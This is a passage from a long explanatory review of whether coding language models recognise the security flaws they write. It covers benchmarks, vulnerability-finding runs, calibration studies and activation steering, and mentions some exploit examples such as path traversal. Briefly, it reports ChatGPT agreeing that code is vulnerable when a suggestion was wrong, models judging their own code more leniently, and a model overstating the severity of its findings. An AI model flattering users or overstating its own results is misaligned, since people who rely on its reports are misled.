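| Give an attack that works | `../../etc/passwd` | No |

It gets two answers right without understanding the flaw at all.

Another ability is pointing out a flaw without being asked. If asked to make `read_file` return bytes instead of text, a model might make the change without mentioning the private folder, even if it could complete every task in the table. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested usually identified vulnerabilities in their own code when asked but rarely mentioned them otherwise.

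A model can also succeed at the harder tasks while failing the easier ones. An agent that tries hundreds of file names could find the working attack without knowing what path traversal is. A model might tell the two versions apart only because the extra slash looks like something a careful programmer would add. *SV-TrustEval-C* (2025), a benchmark for C code, accordingly treats identifying a vulnerability, locating it and repairing it as separate tasks.

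### CoV-Eval and its 54 sound programs

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* concludes that most language models identify vulnerable code well but still tend to write insecure code, which would be direct evidence of a gap between detection and generation. Its benchmark, CoV-Eval, tests both, and the researchers ran it on 20 models, from GPT-4o to open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters.

The detection test used programs that Copilot had written for Pearce and colleagues. The prompt told each model to act as an experienced analyst and warned that the code might have vulnerabilities. The model had to say whether the code was vulnerable, choose the type of flaw from a list of 18, and identify the line responsible. Of the 531 programs, 477 were vulnerable and 54 were not.

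The paper scores the yes-or-no answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that answers "vulnerable" every time has a recall of 100% and a precision of 477/531, or 89.8%. Its F1 is therefore 94.64%.

None of the 20 models scored higher than 94.64%. Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B scored exactly that with 100% recall, so they must have flagged every program. GPT-4o scored 94.62%.

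The published scores are precise enough to work out how many programs each model flagged. GPT-4o's recall of 99.58% means it flagged 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs, and its F1 implies that it also flagged 52 of the 54 programs without vulnerabilities. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other models.

| Model | Vulnerable programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
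| Qwen1.5-14B | 477 (100%) | 54 (100%) | 94.64% |
| GPT-4o | 475 (99.6%) | 52 (96%) | 94.62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 469 (98%) | 48 (89%) | 94.37% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 451 (95%) | 48 (89%) | 92.42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 417 (87%) | 47 (87%) | 88.63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 391 (82%) | 39 (72%) | 86.22% |
| Mistral 7B | 189 (40%) | 14 (26%) | 55.59% |

F1 mostly rewarded models for flagging programs as vulnerable. Llama 2 flagged vulnerable and sound programs at the same rate, so its answers did not distinguish between them. Mistral had the largest difference between the two rates but the lowest F1 of all 20 models. Some of that difference may be chance, since there were only 54 sound programs.

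The researchers chose 54 sound programs to balance the test across types of flaw, counting "not vulnerable" as one more type. That balance makes sense for testing whether a model can name the type, but a yes-or-no test needs many more sound programs, and the researchers had about 600 available. With equal numbers of vulnerable and sound programs, always answering "vulnerable" would score 66.7%, and GPT-4o would score about 67.3% if its rates stayed the same.

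Some flags on programs labelled sound may have been correct, since Pearce and colleagues checked each program for only one weakness. But the conclusion would still be unsupported, because a test with unreliable labels can't show that models recognise sound code.

The claim that models write insecure code is better supported. Depending on the model, 56% to 79% of completions were secure, according to a judge model that agreed with human experts about three quarters of the time. But the F1 scores don't show that the models could detect such flaws, and the paper lists frequent false positives among the main problems. They also don't show that the models lacked the ability, since a prompt that warns of vulnerabilities may lead a model to report one even when it could have told secure code from insecure code.

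The models did far worse at naming the type of flaw. Claude 3 Sonnet was the most accurate at 48.8%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 44.4% and GPT-4o at 42.6%. ChatGLM3-6B, which had flagged every vulnerable program, was right 3.6% of the time. Picking one of the 18 types at random would be right about 5% of the time.

Some wrong answers were probably close to correct, because the list includes both out-of-bounds writes and a general category for memory errors that covers them. The right answers may also be weak evidence of detection, because a program that builds an SQL query suggests SQL injection whether or not it has the flaw, just as opening a file suggested path traversal to the crude reviewer.

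The paper also reports that models better at naming flaws tend to write safer code, though the relationship is loose. Qwen1.5-7B wrote the most secure code of all 20 models but named the type of flaw correctly only 13% of the time.

### Flawed code and its repaired version

A test can avoid this problem by pairing each flawed function with its repaired version. Half the functions are then sound, and a model cannot tell which ones from the topic of the code.

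PrimeVul is a large dataset of this kind, built from real C and C++ projects. According to *Learning to Focus* (2025), the two versions in a pair share at least 80% of their code. *TREAT* (2025) uses 200 of these pairs in a broader test of code models and sorts the answers for each pair into four outcomes: both labels right, both functions labeled vulnerable, both labeled safe, or both labels wrong.

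A pair counts as a success only if the model labels both functions correctly, so a model that flags everything scores zero. A model that flags a share p of all functions at random succeeds on p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of pairs with both functions flagged plus the share with the labels reversed.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better than random guessing and, in most pairs, failed to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 made it worse. The training data had three safe functions for every vulnerable one, and the model seems to have learned that ratio instead of what the flaws look like.

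Those models are now old, but newer ones have also struggled when they see only part of the code. *SecCodePRM* (2026) gives models some earlier code and has them judge whether the next piece is vulnerable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was fairly precise but missed many flaws. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for security did best. A model writing code is in a similar position, because it has to choose each line before the rest of the program exists.

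Paired tests have weaknesses too. A function's safety may depend on code the model doesn't see, and the repairs are public, so a model may remember them from training.

In a newer type of test, the model doesn't see the repaired version and must provide evidence. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow but usually doesn't crash. For `read_file`, the rule would be that it only returns files inside the folder.

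*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model the unrepaired code of projects such as the database SQLite and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs. They counted a bug as found if any input produced different results in the unrepaired and repaired versions, so a model got no credit for simply flagging all the code as buggy.

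In three attempts per bug, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code as an agent. When the researchers told it which rule the code should follow, it found 20. The model's main difficulty was therefore working out what the program should do, rather than finding a way to break a known rule. This means detection is much easier in a study whose question names the suspected flaw.

Newer models did much better without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so these results don't account for false positives. The researchers also assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule, but with 1,000 tries some inputs could have worked by luck.

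### Finding vulnerabilities that nobody knew about

Outside benchmarks, models now find serious flaws that people have missed for years. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, February 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 such flaws in open-source code.

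*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 then spent two weeks on the Firefox browser and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. The researchers first tested the model on old Firefox flaws and were surprised by how many it could reproduce. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, they moved on to unknown ones, which it can't have memorised.

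Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found many more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are ranges of sent data that the receiver has not yet confirmed. When a confirmation arrived, OpenBSD failed to check the start of the range it covered. This is normally harmless, but an attacker can choose a start so far away that a subtraction overflows, and the start then counts as both below the gap and above all the confirmed data. The code deletes the only gap in the list, tries to attach a new one to it, and crashes the machine.

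This bug would be hard to find by matching familiar patterns, because each step looks reasonable and the crash depends on a combination that seems impossible.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) confirms the results, reporting that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs the model had found, 180 of them high severity. Total security fixes rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

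OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports a single run that validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each vulnerability could give someone with an ordinary account more control over the computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that people were already discussing a third of the vulnerabilities publicly.

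### What tools and repeated attempts add

To get these results, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a copy of each project and a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model could then investigate in several steps by reading the code, forming a guess, running the program and using a debugger. At the end, it reported either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with an attack to prove it.

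The researchers ran many copies at once and told each to focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Finally, they gave each report to another copy and asked whether the report was real and interesting. On OpenBSD, they did this about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

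Running a model repeatedly makes even a weak ability to find bugs useful. If one run has a 0.1% chance of finding a bug, a thousand independent runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. But repetition also multiplies false alarms, and most real code is sound, unlike the mostly vulnerable code in CoV-Eval. Suppose 20 of 6,000 files contain a vulnerability, and a reviewer flags 90% of the vulnerable files and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 18 files correctly and 598 wrongly, so only about 3% of its reports are correct.

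Confirming each reported bug solves most of this problem. For memory errors, AddressSanitizer can detect when a running program uses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues write that it perfectly separates real bugs from imagined ones, and that all 112 reports from Opus 4.6's work on Firefox were genuine. But a genuine crash isn't always a security problem, and the reports included only 22 vulnerabilities.

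Mozilla had tried using GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find bugs by reading high-risk code, but they produced too many false positives for this to be practical on a large scale. Agents that could write and run test cases made it practical, because they discarded suspected bugs they couldn't reproduce. Mozilla credits both this and the models themselves, which had become much better by then.

The same approach works for ordinary bugs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads a Python module's code and documentation to work out what its functions should do, then writes tests that try many inputs to find one that breaks the expected behaviour.

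However, requiring a full exploit can hide a model's ability to detect bugs. When Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox bugs it had found and asked for working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a similar test. A test that counted only exploits would have missed most of what Opus 4.6 could detect.

A model that finds a flaw after a thousand runs with a debugger may not spot it when shown the function and asked once. Comparing the results of that longer search with code the model wrote in a single attempt would exaggerate the gap between detection and generation. A fair comparison would allow the same tools and number of attempts for both tasks.

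### How many of the findings are real

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 open-source vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Security experts, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, in a separate sample of 27 findings, the model got the severity wrong in 14 and overstated it in 13 of those.

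People can't check findings as fast as models produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October and had reviewed about 6,000.

The results were much less impressive for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

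The method may partly explain this, since the model confirmed its findings by rereading the code and the report mentions no test attacks. But running the code would not have removed the three false positives, because the behaviour was real and the only question was whether it counted as a flaw. There was also less left to find, since other AI tools had already led to 200–300 fixes in under a year. The same report described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

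These figures all concern precision. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects. Echo cut 446 findings to 121 potential issues by removing repeats, false positives and other unsuitable reports. Of these issues, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by only one.

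On average, each model found about 48 of the 121 flaws, and probably a smaller share of all the flaws in the code. The low overlap doesn't prove that the models have different skills, because two runs of the same model might also find different flaws.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* discusses the argument by some sceptics that Mythos Preview is less exceptional than Anthropic suggests. Their evidence includes a study by the security company AISLE in which cheaper models identified the same bugs. The study supports their argument less if those models saw only the relevant code than if they had to search a whole project, because recognising a flaw in one function is much easier than finding that function among thousands.

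Failing to find a flaw is also weak evidence that code is sound. A proof is stronger evidence, and models can now write proofs too. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a proof covers only the stated property, so a proof that `read_file` never misuses memory would not rule out the attack on the private folder.

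## The same model as writer and reviewer

Researchers have to test the same model as both writer and reviewer to show that it writes flaws it could have recognised. Many show a model its own vulnerable code and count how often the model flags it, but don't check whether the model also flags secure code.

### A test with matched code

In a fair test, a model would first write code for tasks that don't mention security. Researchers would run functional and security tests on the programs and set aside any that don't work. In a fresh session, they would show the model each remaining program and ask whether it is vulnerable, without naming a flaw or saying who wrote the code. They would also show it a copy of each insecure program with only the flaws fixed.

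Reviewing code in a fresh session matters because models judge code more leniently when the prompt presents it as their own, especially when it appears as their previous turn in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports this effect from tests of ten models.

In an invented example, a model writes working code for 100 tasks, and 60 of the programs are insecure. The model then reviews all 100 programs, along with repaired versions of the 60 insecure ones.

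| Programs under review | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's 60 insecure programs | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| The model's 40 secure programs | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Repaired versions of the 60 insecure programs | 51 | 9 | 85% |

The model flagged 90% of its flawed programs (first row) and only half of its 40 secure ones (second row). This difference may not show that the model recognises its own flaws, because the secure programs came from different tasks. If most of them sort lists or format dates, the model may have passed half of them just because nothing in them looked dangerous.

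That difference is absent in the third row, where the model flagged nearly every program. It passed only nine repaired programs, so it judged both versions correctly for at most nine of the 60 tasks. A reviewer that flagged the same share of these 120 programs at random would get about seven pairs right. So at most nine of the 54 flaws that the model seemed to recognise count as recognised, and most of those nine could be luck.

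*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports only the equivalent of the first row. Five models reviewed programs they had written themselves, 89 in total, each with a flaw that an automated prover had confirmed by finding an input that triggers it. The models flagged 70 of the 89 (79%). Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, which could mean that it detects these flaws reliably or that it flags everything.

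Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models know enough to identify such flaws but fail to apply that knowledge when writing code. They contrast the 79% with the 56% of programs that contained a flaw in their main experiment. But that experiment used more prompts and a partly different set of models, and a model with no knowledge of security could produce both figures.

Some of the flaws are also debatable. A typical one is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for `n` integers, but too little if the multiplication overflows. The prover assumed 32-bit arithmetic, but on an ordinary 64-bit computer the product doesn't overflow for any positive 32-bit `n`, so a reviewer who approved the code may have been right. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analyser.

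In other studies, one model reviews code that a different model wrote. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found between 44 and 46 of 56 vulnerabilities in code that developers had obtained from earlier GPT models. The three models also reported several types of vulnerability in a harmless file whose only line wrote to an error log.

### ChatGPT's answers about its own programs

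The claim that models recognise flaws in their own code goes back at least to *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* by Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023). They asked ChatGPT for 21 short programs, each for a task prone to a particular flaw, then questioned it about the results. Only five were secure at first.

Khoury and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was aware of potential vulnerabilities but often wrote code that contained them. One program it wrote saved a user's input in a database and was open to SQL injection. When the researchers showed ChatGPT a textbook attack string, it identified the flaw and rewrote the query safely. Another program stored passwords unprotected, and ChatGPT readily agreed that this was bad practice.

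However, in most cases they hinted at the answer by showing ChatGPT a malicious input or asking about a specific weakness. When they asked an open question about a program that processes zip archives, ChatGPT answered that the program was secure. It said the program was, or could be, vulnerable to two attacks that use zip files only after they named those attacks.

ChatGPT also agreed when the suggestion was wrong. One program removed backslashes from text. An attacker can exploit such code if it is slow on long inputs, but this program was fast enough to be safe. ChatGPT said it was vulnerable. Its correct answers about other programs may partly reflect a tendency to agree that a named flaw is present.

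Even a correct explanation didn't always lead to a good repair. ChatGPT explained clearly how to stop users of a file server from reaching files outside the public folder. Its revised code checked that the file's path contained the folder's path and that the input was alphanumeric, but Khoury and colleagues judged both checks easy to bypass. For a web page vulnerable to cross-site scripting, ChatGPT described suitable precautions, then wrote a page without them, and produced a secure one only after several more requests.

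### Plausible mistakes

Vulnerabilities often have names and standard explanations, while an ordinary bug may be specific to one program. Two studies of ordinary bugs suggest different conclusions.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions, including HumanEval coding problems, and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The results were encouraging, and improved with model size and when the prompt included several of the model's other answers to the same question. Because the test included both correct and wrong answers, a model could not do well by rating every answer as probably wrong.

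*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on harder cases, using wrong programs that a model was reasonably likely to write and that passed weak checks, such as compiling. Models often accepted these programs as correct. When asked what such a program would output, they often gave the output of a correct program instead. Asking a model to repair one of these programs was often less likely to succeed than asking it to write a new one.

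The choice of programs may explain much of the difference. If many of a model's mistakes are obvious, it can judge its own work fairly well while still accepting the mistakes that look right. Human readers are also most likely to miss those mistakes.

Gu and colleagues found that a model's plausible mistakes confused other models about as much as they confused the model that made them. The difficulty therefore did not come mainly from a model reviewing its own code, and having another model of the time review it would not have solved the problem.

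### Four newer models on 200 tasks

Agents often plan before they write code, so researchers can compare what a model wrote about security with the code it then produced. The Weather Report, a research organisation headed by Ilya Kabanov, did this in a study published in July 2026. The security company Checkmarx initiated and funded the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions.

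Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* covers Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each run in its own command-line agent. The models attempted 200 SusVibes tasks, in which an agent rebuilds a feature that was once vulnerable. The paper reports that 83–95% of the solutions worked, up from 44–61% one model generation earlier, but 24–36% both worked and were secure.

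*Zombie CVEs* and Checkmarx's *The Next Model Won’t Fix This* treat this last figure as a share of all solutions, while *Capability Without Security* describes it as a share of the working ones. Reading it as a share of all solutions conflicts with another published figure, that 65–75% of working solutions were vulnerable. If 36% of a model's solutions were secure and working, and no more than 95% worked, then at most 62% of the working ones were vulnerable.

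The second reading gives 64–76%, which fits, but the rate of secure, working code could then be as low as 20%. On either reading, most of the working code was vulnerable.

### When the plan names the defence

In one of the tasks, an agent rebuilt a feature of Starlette, a Python web framework, and reintroduced a path traversal flaw that Starlette's developers had fixed in 2023. The original mistake was the same as in `read_file`. Starlette also served files from neighbouring folders whose names began with the public folder's name.

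Kabanov examined some of the failures in detail. In several, the agent had written a threat model, which is a list of likely attacks and ways to prevent them. The list included exactly the defence the task needed, but the agent then left that defence out of the code. A Checkmarx executive quoted by Lagonsin (2026) in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* calls this "an execution gap" rather than a knowledge gap.

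These cases are the most direct evidence so far of a model failing to use knowledge it has, but they are weaker evidence if each threat model contained many defences, because a long enough list will include the right one by chance. Claude listed far too many weaknesses when Zhao and colleagues asked it to predict them for SusVibes tasks.

It would also help to know how often the successful solutions began with a plan that named the defence. *SecReason* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using the reasoning that models write before their code. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the reasoning mentioned security at least as often when the final code was secure as when it was insecure, with differences of up to 29 percentage points. Mentioning security therefore seems to be associated with safer code, though this doesn't show that it makes the code safer. Models also write secure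 code without mentioning security in their reasoning. On the *CWEval* tasks, between 13% and 79% of the secure solutions came with reasoning that mentioned it, depending on the model.

Naming a defence also takes less knowledge than implementing it. A programmer could write down the right plan for `read_file`, "Make sure the path stays inside the public folder", and still use the check that misses `/srv/files-private`. A faulty check may therefore still come from a gap in knowledge, though a missing check is much harder to explain that way.

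Checkmarx also argues that the models reintroduce the flaws even though their training data probably included the public fixes. That is weaker evidence, since a model can train on a fix without learning when to apply it.

### Reminders, threat models and reviews

Kabanov tested several ways to get safer code from the same models. The table gives the results and approximate costs that Checkmarx reports.

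| Added step | Secure and working | Tokens, compared with writing the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24–36% | 1× |
| One-line reminder to follow best practices | 1–8 points higher | Not given |
| Threat model before coding | 43–49% | 2× |
| Threat model, then a security review of the code | 47–56% | 2.5× |

Raising the reasoning effort to its maximum did not improve security in a small test, and it halved the number of working solutions. But a specific instruction to think about attacks helped considerably.

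Lagonsin puts the cost of the extra steps much higher, at four to five times the cost of writing the code. The two accounts would be consistent if the threat model cost 2 times as much as writing the code and the review another 2.5 times, but neither gives this breakdown.

The secure-and-working rate is a better measure here than the number of flaws a review reports, because it falls when false alarms lead to changes that break the program.

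The review step raised the ends of the range by only 4 and 7 percentage points, although about half the tasks were still failing when it began. If the models had recognised most of the remaining flaws and known how to fix them, the gain should have been much larger. The figures don't show whether the reviews missed the flaws or the repairs failed.

Checkmarx describes the success rates for the added steps as cumulative. If this means a task counts as solved once any stage succeeds, part of the gain may come from having more attempts. A useful control would spend the same number of tokens on fresh solutions without mentioning security.

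### How confident models are in their own code

A model can also estimate the probability that its code is secure, which is more informative than a yes or no. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote 20 programs for each of 100 security-sensitive Python tasks at each of six temperatures, which came to 36,000 programs across the three models. In a separate request, the researchers asked each model for the probability that each of its programs was secure.

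The models were heavily overconfident that their programs were secure. GPT-4o-mini's average stated probability was about 46 percentage points higher than the share of its programs that counted as secure. The difference was about 24 points for Gemini and 40 for Qwen.

Much of this comes from a mismatch between the question and the label. The model was told to assume that the program passed its functional tests, but a program was labeled "secure" only if it actually passed those tests and withstood the attacks. Most of the 36,000 programs failed the functional tests, so they were labeled insecure whether or not anyone could exploit them.

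The published figures show how large the effect could be:

| Model | Working | Working and secure (the label) | Secure, as a share of working | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 14% | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% | 17% | 31% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14% | 6% | 44% | 47% |

If GPT-4o-mini had answered 39% for every program, it would have been right on average for the question it received, but the study would have recorded 25 points of overconfidence. Its actual confidence was about 21 points too high, instead of 46, when compared with the share of working programs that were secure. Gemini's was about 9 points too high and Qwen's about 2. This calculation assumes that the broken programs would have been secure as often as the others if they had worked.

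An average can be correct even when the answers about individual programs are wrong, so Siddiq and colleagues also report the calibration error. They group programs with similar confidence scores, find the difference between the average confidence and the share labelled secure in each group, and average these differences. When they counted only working programs, the error fell from 46 to 29 points for GPT-4o-mini, from 25 to 15 for Gemini and from 41 to 29 for Qwen. The mismatch therefore explains about a third of this error, and real miscalibration remains.

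But the study measures how far to trust a model's stated confidence, not how well the model can separate its secure programs from its insecure ones. A model that assigned 39% to every working program would have almost no calibration error and no ability to tell secure code from insecure code. A model could also always score secure programs higher than insecure ones and still be badly calibrated, because all its scores were too high.

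The models were even more overconfident about whether their code worked. Qwen's average confidence was about 91%, but only 14% of its programs passed the functional tests. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that test failures often depend on details the model isn't given, such as the exact output format a test requires, while many vulnerabilities are visible in the code.

### Conflicting figures for false trust

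Siddiq and colleagues call it false trust when a model rates a program at least 80% likely to be secure and the program is labelled insecure. In their first results, this happened with 33.9% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 17.5% of Gemini's and 38.3% of Qwen's. Later in the paper, the figures for the same tasks are 16.9%, 9.6% and 9.0%.

Both sets are averages over the same six temperatures, and the captions describe the same way of asking for confidence. The paper gives no reason for the difference. The shares of secure programs are identical in both, so the difference probably comes from the confidence scores rather than the test results. Two separate rounds of questioning would explain it, but that is a guess. Qwen has the most false trust in one set and the least in the other, so the study doesn't support a ranking of the models.

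At least 70% of GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence programs were labelled insecure, although the paper puts the figure at about 33%. Its 33.9% is the share of all the model's programs that were both high-confidence and insecure. Only 14% of all the programs were secure, so even if every one of those was high-confidence, insecure programs would make up at least 70% of the high-confidence group. A developer who skipped reviewing that group would have accepted far more insecure code than the paper implies.

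### Confidence in larger projects

False trust rose to between 70% and 83% on 125 tasks from real repositories. GPT-4o-mini was at least 80% confident in almost every patch labelled insecure, so its confidence did not help identify insecure patches.

Besides differing in size from the first set, these tasks asked the model to patch a known vulnerability described in the prompt rather than write a new feature. Patches that stopped the project from building also counted as insecure. Siddiq and colleagues attribute between 45% and 82% of the rise in calibration error to these failed builds, depending on the model.

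Among patches that built successfully, the calibration error was 50 to 52 points for all three models. That was 27 points higher than on the self-contained tasks for Gemini, 10 points higher for Qwen, and only 4 points higher for GPT-4o-mini. This is fairly good evidence that larger projects make Gemini worse at judging security, but weak evidence that they do the same to GPT-4o-mini.

### Repairs guided by the model's doubts

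Low confidence might still help decide which programs to repair. Siddiq and colleagues adjusted the models' confidence using results from half of the self-contained tasks. On the other half, they returned every program with an adjusted score below 50% to the model that wrote it and told it to fix any vulnerabilities and keep the program working. The model had up to three attempts.

At most 2.4% of the repairs produced a working, secure program. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen broke about 70% of the programs that had worked, so the share of all their programs that were both working and secure fell by about half. Gemini broke only 7% but repaired none.

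No model repaired a flaw that required replacing an unsafe function. For example, Python's `pickle` can run an attacker's code when it loads data, and the usual remedy is to switch to the safer `json`. The models tended to keep the unsafe function and add superficial checks around it.

When the researchers explicitly allowed such replacements, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini removed 42%. But only 4.6% of GPT-4o-mini's repairs and none of Gemini's also passed the functional tests. Adding two examples of secure code to the prompt raised the share of vulnerabilities removed to 61–65% across the three models, but at most 3.3% of the results were both working and secure.

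These success rates probably understate the models' knowledge of security. Many of the programs were broken before the repair, so fixing a vulnerability would not make them pass the functional tests. The tests were also so strict that, with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini failed mainly because its output lacked a final line break. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish security failures from failures to fit the test program.

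All three models are also weaker than the best ones available in 2026. Qwen3-Coder-Next is the only one released that year, and it wrote less working code than the other two.

### How much of the gap remains

None of these studies runs the whole test with matched code. Among studies of recent agents, the one by Sun and colleagues comes closest. They did not count vague warnings as detections, which makes their detection rates more convincing than the 79% in *Broken by Default*. However, they too had the agents review only vulnerable code.

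Comparing several programs for the same task avoids that problem, because a reviewer does no better by distrusting all of them. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, showed a language model a finished program in two settings, a security review and a style review, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the program's tokens. They tested this on 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks.

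The method picked a secure program from a model's candidates in 74% of cases, better than a leading model acting as a judge. A model's probabilities can therefore contain information about security that asking it directly doesn't reveal. But the model that supplies the probabilities can be a different one from the model that wrote the code, so the result doesn't measure the gap between the flaws a single model writes and those it can detect.

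Kabanov's results allow a rough estimate of that gap. Initially, 64–76% of solutions failed. With a threat model and a review, the share of solutions that were both secure and working rose by 20 to 23 percentage points. The same models could therefore solve about three in ten of the tasks they had first failed, if the added instructions gave no hints about particular flaws and the gain did not come just from extra attempts. This is far below the 79% estimated by counting flagged programs. The remaining failures could include flaws that the models recognised but could not repair, as well as flaws they never noticed.

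## What the model represents while it writes insecure code

A model's answers about its code are indirect evidence of what it represented while writing that code. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. These numbers contain information about security, and changing them can make the code safer. It is harder to show that a model detects a flaw while writing it.

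### Layers, probes and steering vectors

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result. The layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can still be present after the last layer. The model then converts the latest token's activations into probabilities for the next token.

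To build a probe for security, researchers run the model on programs labelled secure or insecure and record the activations at one layer. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from those activations. The classifier usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it predicts the label well on programs it was not trained on, the activations contain information related to the label.

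A steering vector uses the same recordings to change what the model writes. The simplest version is the difference in means:

v = (mean activations for secure code) − (mean activations for insecure code)

Suppose there were only two activations. Two secure programs give (3, 1) and (5, 2), and two insecure ones give (1, 2) and (3, 1). The means are (4, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), so their difference, v, is (2, 0). The second activation varies between programs, but its average is the same for both kinds, so the second entry of v is 0.

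While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of v to its activations a at a chosen layer:

a ← a + αv

With α = 1, the activations (1, 2) become (3, 2), and the later layers use these new values. A negative α pushes the model towards insecure code. The model's parameters stay the same.

### A security direction in Llama 3.1

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) built such a vector from pairs of programs that differ in security. Each prompt showed both versions, labelled (A) and (B), and asked the model to choose one. The prompts didn't mention security. The researchers added each letter in turn as the answer and recorded the activations, varying which letter went with the secure version. They found that about 50 pairs gave a stable vector.

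In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for secure and insecure choices separated clearly at layer 15, but not at layers 5 or 25. The researchers then added the steering vector at each layer in turn and counted how often the model changed its choice. Steering worked well at layers 13 to 15 and had little effect in early or late layers. It pushed the model towards the insecure program more easily than towards the secure one.

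Security vectors from Python, C++ and Java code pointed in similar directions. In Llama 3.1, the security vector was almost perpendicular to a vector for functional correctness, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). In DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the similarity was 0.44. Some models may therefore represent bugs and vulnerabilities largely separately.

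Wendlinger and colleagues compared the activations for each token with the security vector to find out whether models notice flaws as they write. Their published example has two password functions, one of which uses the outdated algorithm MD5. The tokens closest to the secure direction were all in the safe function, and those furthest from it were all in the MD5 function. They conclude that models are often "aware" of security flaws during generation but write the insecure code anyway.

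However, the model computes a token's activations only after the software has picked that token. Activations from insecure code could therefore reflect detection of a flaw already written, rather than an earlier signal that failed to prevent it. A test for an earlier signal has to use activations from before the flaw appears.

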